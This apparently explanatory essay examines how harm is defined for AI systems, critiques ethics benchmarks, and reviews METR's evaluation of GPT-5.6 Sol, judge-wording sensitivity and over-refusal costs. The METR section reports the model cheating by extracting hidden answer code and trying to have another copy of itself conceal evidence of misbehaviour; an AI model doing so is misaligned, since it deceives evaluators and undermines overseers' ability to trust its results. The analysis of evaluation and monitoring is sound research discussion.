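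Anthropic's constitution favours helping Tom. When a legal activity is dangerous only to the person asking, it says Claude should weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Claude would probably give Tom a plan with warnings, and would be much more careful if he seemed to have an eating disorder. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids encouraging or enabling self-harm. A fast for self-discipline is probably not self-harm, so an OpenAI model might also help and suggest that Tom see a doctor. But it would have to judge when a diet becomes self-harm, and two careful models could judge this differently without either misreading the rules.

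Fasting plans are also easy to find online, so Claude could reason that its help makes little difference to Tom. This reasoning applies the counterfactual comparative account and has the same problem with preemption. If five assistants each give Tom the plan because the other four would have done so, each can truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing. Anthropic treats the difference Claude's help makes as one consideration among several, so the problem matters less, but Claude still has to decide how much weight to give that consideration.

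### When someone may decide for others

People who must report incidents need a definition to work with, and the philosophical argument could continue for centuries. The fact that somebody chose the definitions in these texts is therefore not an objection to them. But a choice that is acceptable for one purpose may be improper for another.

A company can reasonably decide that its assistant will not write fasting plans. Tom may find this annoying, but he can ask elsewhere. But if the company also used its definition to report that its assistant had harmed nobody that year, or to refuse Tom compensation for his wrist, it would be judging its own case and limiting what other people can complain about. People who never agreed to a definition should have more say in it the more they stand to lose from it. By this standard, the hospital's policy document is a poor basis for rejecting the family's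 claim.

The EU has a better claim to define harm for other people than a company does. Voters can replace their representatives, the drafts and amendments are public, and somebody who disagrees with a regulator's interpretation can go to court. These safeguards give people a reason to comply with the definition while they campaign to change it, which they wouldn't have if a company had announced it. They don't show that the definition is correct, and an elected parliament can adopt a cruel one. But people outside the EU had no vote on the AI Act, and some of them will use systems that companies have redesigned to comply with it.

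Some would rather leave these decisions to experts, who know more than voters and, in the DICES ratings, were more cautious. But Tantalaki and colleagues warn that experts may consider too narrow a range of harms, and that other people may notice everyday consequences experts miss. How much weight expertise deserves also depends on what people disagree about. A doctor is the right person to tell Ana how likely Tom is to faint. She can also describe to Ben what the fifth day without food is like, though someone who has been through it may describe it better. She has no special authority in a disagreement with Carla, who accepts every medical fact but denies that a freely chosen hardship is a harm.

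Whoever decides what counts as harm can at least state their definition. Truong and colleagues observe that researchers often choose ad hoc which kinds of unfairness to measure. They propose that anyone measuring unfairness should specify the harm or benefit, the differences between people that should not affect it, and the differences that can justify unequal treatment. They do not say what the answers should be. If the psychiatrists who disagreed about AI-generated replies had to state their standards in a similar way, they would still disagree, but a patient could see which of them shared her idea of getting better.

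## What an ethical test of a machine measures

AI researchers usually test whether a machine meets an institution's definition of harm or good conduct by using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark for image recognition might contain 10,000 photographs with labels such as "apple", and score a system by how many labels it gets right. These labels are the benchmark's ground truth, meaning the correct answers used for scoring.

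Researchers have built tests of the same kind for ethics. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) that no such test can show how ethical a system is. Their 2025 version defends the same conclusion, with some additions.

### Looking for an answer key

The label "apple" is correct if the photograph shows an apple, whatever anyone thinks about it. For "wrong" to be a correct label for lying to a patient in the same way, there would have to be a moral fact that makes it correct, and the labellers would have to know it. Moral realism is the view that such facts exist. According to LaCroix and Luccioni, anyone who builds an ethics benchmark assumes moral realism, usually without arguing for it, although many philosophers reject it.

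*Non-cognitivists* think that moral claims do not state facts and so cannot be true or false. On A. J. Ayer's version, someone who calls a lie wrong is expressing a feeling about it, much as if he had booed. *Error theorists* such as J. L. Mackie think that moral claims are meant to state facts, but are all false because there are no moral facts. For them, "lying is wrong" is false in the same way as "Saturn rules your career". If either group is right, a test cannot compare a system's answers with the moral facts.

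Researchers have often tested systems on moral dilemmas. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push the man, although both actions kill one person and save five.

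LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, explains that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a paper about abortion, because readers were less likely to have already taken sides about trolleys. She used such cases to ask why it might be permissible to cause a death in one situation and not in another, and suggested that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them. This is a possible explanation of people's reactions and doesn't establish which reactions are right. LaCroix holds that dilemmas have no right answer "by design". On this view, testing a self-driving car on a trolley problem measures only whether its choice matches the answer preferred by whoever marks the test.

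A tester could grade a machine's answers by public opinion, for instance by using the Moral Machine's data on whom a car should spare. But the test would then measure agreement with the players, and a majority's opinion doesn't establish what a car ought to do. A month after the original study appeared, three of its researchers published a proposal to automate such decisions by combining people's votes. LaCroix and Luccioni worry that a company could advertise its car as more ethical than a rival's because it scored well on this data.

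Their last premise is meant to work even if realism is true. No set of test cases can include everything a machine will meet, and the rare situations it leaves out can be the dangerous ones. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can at worst lose, but in 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the street. Its software had alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and it made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Adding such people to the test would help protect them, but the test would still omit other situations.

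### How much of the argument survives

The argument about realism supports a weaker conclusion than the one LaCroix and Luccioni draw. Benchmark builders who assume realism without defending it are not entitled to say that their test measures how ethical a system is. But concluding that no test could measure this would require realism to be false, which LaCroix and Luccioni say they are not trying to show.

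The point about dilemmas also depends on the point about realism. Chess puzzles are difficult by design, but they have solutions. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, may well think the footbridge case has a solution too, however unpleasant. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that testers could use dilemmas if somebody had established that a theory like utilitarianism was correct. Part of the dispute between realists and their opponents is whether dilemmas have correct answers even though people don't agree on them.

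It is also not obvious that a test needs moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that an engineer can build a system to sort pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses, and can mark its answers right or wrong, even though unicorns do not exist. They reply that the pictures exist and that people agree about what a unicorn looks like. If there are no moral facts, a tester can collect accurate data about preferences or social conventions but not about morality, and so measures a substitute.

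This is a good reply to someone who wants to call the result a measure of ethics, but it allows that people who reject realism can have standards of correctness. Mackie pointed out in *Ethics* (1977) that judges at a sheepdog trial can mark the dogs correctly or incorrectly once they have a definite standard, even though nothing in the world makes it the right standard. The non-cognitivist Simon Blackburn went further. He argued that someone who thinks moral claims express attitudes can still call some of those claims true and others mistaken, because people can criticise their own attitudes as ignorant or inconsistent. An error theorist can therefore mark a machine's answers against the rules of medical ethics without believing that those rules describe moral facts, but can't say that a patient who rejects the rules has overlooked a moral fact.

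LaCroix accepts much of this. He imagines an opponent of realism who says that survey data are the closest we can get to a measure of ethical behaviour. He answers that this is true but beside the point, because researchers often present their results as if they had measured something more. The remaining dispute is mostly about how researchers should describe what their tests measure.

### Whether easy cases are enough

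A tester could avoid dilemmas and ask only about cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether a nurse may steal a patient's painkillers. Moral realists and non-realists can agree on the answer even if they disagree about what makes it correct. This seems a reasonable way to catch a badly flawed system, although such questions are more difficult to write than one might expect.

ETHICS, probably the most-cited set of questions for testing the ethical abilities of language models, contains short scenarios labelled by paid online workers. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), the philosophers Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin drew 100 questions at random from each of its sections on utilitarianism, deontology (the view that morality consists mainly of duties) and virtue ethics. The utilitarianism questions describe two scenarios and ask which is more pleasant. The philosophers disagreed with the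 official answer to 19% of these and thought 17% gave too little context to answer. Of the deontology questions, 8% needed more context and 18% did not test ethics, because anyone who knew what was physically impossible could answer them.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin suggest that their labels are more expert than the workers', but a philosophy degree does not obviously make someone a better judge of what is pleasant. The 19% therefore shows that people disagree about these answers, not that the workers were wrong. Disagreement alone still damages the test, because on the sampled pairs a model that always gave the philosophers' answer would score 81%, lower than one that reached 90% by imitating the workers.

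They also object to what the questions measure. Many utilitarians are not hedonists, so they would want to know more about each scenario than how pleasant it is. The deontology questions test whether a model can follow rules, but some utilitarians also recommend following rules, and differ from deontologists about how to choose them.

Even if a test's labels were perfect, a model could answer well and still behave badly. One of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in wrote that it should not do unauthorised damage, so it would presumably have answered a test question about this correctly. Easy questions also omit most of what people want to know. A model that knows not to steal painkillers may still be very bad at deciding how bluntly to describe a prognosis. Failing an easy question is therefore strong evidence of a problem with a system, but passing one is only weak evidence that the system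 has no problems.

The argument from rare cases has a similar answer. It also applies to driving tests and drug trials, which are useful even though they cannot cover everything. A tester can often calculate how high the failure rate could still be. If a system passes 1,000 cases drawn at random from the situations it will meet, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 1,000. An assistant that has a million conversations a day could still fail in nearly 3,000 of them. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million cases without a failure. The calculation does not apply to a benchmark with invented questions, because those are not a random sample of what users will ask. LaCroix and Luccioni are right that a benchmark cannot certify a system for every situation, but a tester who states the limits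 of the sample does not claim that it can.

### Testing against a stated standard

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers stop calling models ethical and talk about values instead. A developer should claim only that a model M aligns with values V in context C, and should specify all three. For the hospital's scan reader, V might be "finds at least as many operable tumours as our doctors do", and C might be adult patients at that hospital. Anyone can check this claim without taking a view on moral realism, so the objection about ground truth doesn't apply to it.

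They prefer the word "values" because they think values are "unambiguously relative", which forces researchers to specify whose values they mean. This can't be right as a general claim about values. They describe error theory as the view that there are no *objective* values, and nobody would need such a theory if everyone already agreed that values are relative. They could reply that by "values" they mean whatever a particular person or group cares about. That makes the word relative, but a system could then align perfectly with vile values, as a version of Delphi trained in a slave-owning society could. Specifying whose values they are would at least make them visible, so that other people could object to them.

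V also has to be specific enough to determine a verdict. Two testers could apply "respects patients' dignity" to the same conversation and reach opposite conclusions.

A position paper from August 2026 seems at first to recommend the reverse. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers already measure values and very little else. They separate two tasks:

- In the *moral value problem*, a model has to predict how a population will judge a question. The answer is a distribution, P(j | q, π), which gives the probability of each judgement j on question q in population π.
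- In the *moral norm problem*, a model has to apply a moral theory T to a question. It must produce both a judgement and a justification, and the justification must validly derive the judgement from the principles of T and the relevant features of the case.

A model can solve either the value problem or the norm problem without solving the other. Suppose that 70% of the public would let an assistant write Tom's plan for a week-long fast. A model that predicts this figure exactly has solved the value problem for that question, even if it cannot give any reasons. Another model might correctly work out that some strict theory of duties to oneself forbids the fast. That model has solved the norm problem, even though most of the public would allow the plan.

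The two tasks are easy to confuse when the subject is harm. Researchers have given language models questionnaires that measure how much weight a person gives to care and harm. A high score shows that the model treats harm as important. But a utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a follower of Immanuel Kant refuses to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent. Both could get the highest score and still disagree about whether to push the man off the footbridge. Kierans and colleagues also cite a study in which models answered each of two such questionnaires consistently, but the general values they endorsed in one conflicted with their judgements of concrete wrongs in the other.

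The two proposals are fairly close despite their different vocabulary. A moral theory can take the place of V in LaCroix and Luccioni's formula, and a test of whether a model applies Kant's principles correctly does not assume that Kant was right. Both papers argue that researchers should stop presenting agreement with a population as moral competence. They differ about which test is missing, and Kierans and colleagues admit that theirs lacks ground truth. Nobody has written down in a standard form what each theory implies for a wide range of cases, so the developers of each benchmark write their own version. Experts could write a standard list, but they would disagree about parts of it. Kantians have argued for two centuries about what it means to use someone merely as a means, so whether a derivation from that principle counts as valid may depend on which Kantian judges it.

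### Three scores for one model

A stated standard can still leave out a decision that changes the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an attempt to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was mainly of skill, but scoring it required judging the model's conduct.

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model would succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and records how often the model succeeds at tasks of each length. The horizon does not describe how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

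GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Suppose that a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person a day. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate on these tasks can be 30%, 60% or 80%, depending on how the tester treats the cheating. Under the first rule its horizon is probably shorter than a day, because it succeeds less than half the time, while under the other two it is longer. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ in the same way:

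| Treatment of cheating | Success in the invented example | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 out of 10 | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 3 out of 5 | About 71 hours |
| Count it as success | 8 out of 10 | Over 270 hours |

Each rule measures something different. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures how well the model does the work as set. This could underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing mark by any means. That may interest someone who worries about what the model could do for a criminal, but finding an answer in hidden code does not show that the model can do a month of programming. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as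 on the others, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. Even under the usual rule, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. When METR discards the cheating, the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. The 270-hour estimate is also far longer than any task in the test. METR relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research.

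What counts as cheating also depends on the instructions. METR thinks the prompts and exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If a task does not forbid looking at the test files, a model that reads them may be cheating or may just be thorough, and the tester has to decide which. The answer depends on what somebody meant to permit, as it does with authorised scope.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR says it might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A record with no violations is therefore good evidence of good behaviour only if the testers would probably have noticed hidden violations.

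### One definition of harm in twelve wordings

Tests of harmful answers usually use another language model, the judge, to label each answer as harmful or not. The tested model's score is the share of its answers labelled harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the definition of harm fixed and changed only the wording of the judge's instructions.

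Six models each answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard set covering subjects such as weapons, cybercrime and copyright. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the answers, including its own, with each of 12 versions of instructions that Zhang wrote. The instructions told the judge to assess an answer either claim by claim or as a whole, and either did or did not tell it that it was an experienced safety expert. Zhang worded each of these four combinations in three ways. All 12 versions defined a harmful answer as one with specific, usable information that enables the harmful behaviour in the request.

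The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording. Most of this range appeared among three wordings of a single combination that were supposed to mean the same thing. GPT-4.1's share stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. DeepSeek V3 had the worst score under every wording, so the test could detect a large difference between models, but it could not reliably rank models with closer scores. GLM-5 looked more harmful than Claude Sonnet under some wordings and less harmful under others.

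Most of the instability came from copyright, where the overall rate changed by 39.6 percentage points between the strictest and most lenient wordings. No other category changed by more than 5.4 points. People also disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text at length is harmful, so the wording seems to have mattered most where the definition was least clear. The rate for harassment did not change, but this is weak evidence that the judge is reliable there, because it found no harmful answers in that category under any wording.

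Zhang notes that the third wording of each combination tended to be the strictest, and that one of its versions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" where others used titles such as "senior AI safety evaluator". The job title can't fully explain the strictness, since the third wording was also strict in the versions that gave the judge no title.

A second experiment used three different judges. GLM-5 rated 14.2% of answers harmful, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. But GLM-5 received all the strict third wordings, and when Claude Sonnet used those wordings in the first experiment, its rates for the six models averaged about 17%. GLM-5 may therefore have been the more lenient of the two. Zhang acknowledges that this experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording. Neither experiment shows which wording is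 most accurate, because Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison.

### The cost of refusing

A harm rate counts only harmful responses, not mistaken refusals. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 0% on HarmBench but be useless. Refusing can also hurt people, for example if an assistant will not tell a frightened parent how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler.

Suppose a tester gives two assistants 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The first assistant answers 10 of the dangerous requests and refuses 5 of the harmless ones. The second is more cautious. It answers 2 dangerous requests and refuses 40 harmless ones, which is 8 fewer harmful answers but 35 more needless refusals. The cautious assistant is the better choice if one harmful answer is more than about 4.4 times as bad as one needless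 refusal (35 ÷ 8).

But the tester chose to split the requests evenly between dangerous and harmless. If only one in 100 such requests is dangerous in real use, then out of 10,000 the cautious assistant still gives 8 fewer harmful answers but makes 3,465 more needless refusals. It is then the better choice only if a harmful answer is more than about 433 times as bad as a needless refusal. That could easily be true of instructions for making a nerve agent, and is very unlikely to be true of song lyrics. A single score that combines both mistakes includes a judgement of this kind, and readers can dispute it only if the tester publishes the two rates separately.

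### What a safety claim has to state

If the hospital announces that its scan reader is "safe", the family has nothing to check. A report that lets other people test its conclusion has to state at least:

- which version of the system the testers used, and which safeguards were switched on;
- what counted as a failure, compared with what baseline, and who chose that standard;
- where the test cases came from, and which real situations they represent;
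- who or what judged the results, with the exact instructions, and how much the results changed under other reasonable wordings;
- how the testers counted awkward outcomes, such as cheating or answers that the judge could not classify, and what the score would be under the other rules;
- how often the system did what it should not have done, and how often it failed to do what it should have;
- how uncertain the figures are, and whether the system could have recognised that it was in a test;
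- who could change or block the report.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol does well on the last of these. It discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, and that the company could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on its private information. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the review, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

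The hospital could replace "safe" with much more useful figures: how many operable tumours version 3 of its scan reader found without a doctor's help, how many the hospital's doctors found in the same scans without seeing the reader's answers, and how many only the doctors found. The family could ask another radiologist to reread the scans, and argue that the hospital should have had a doctor check every scan.
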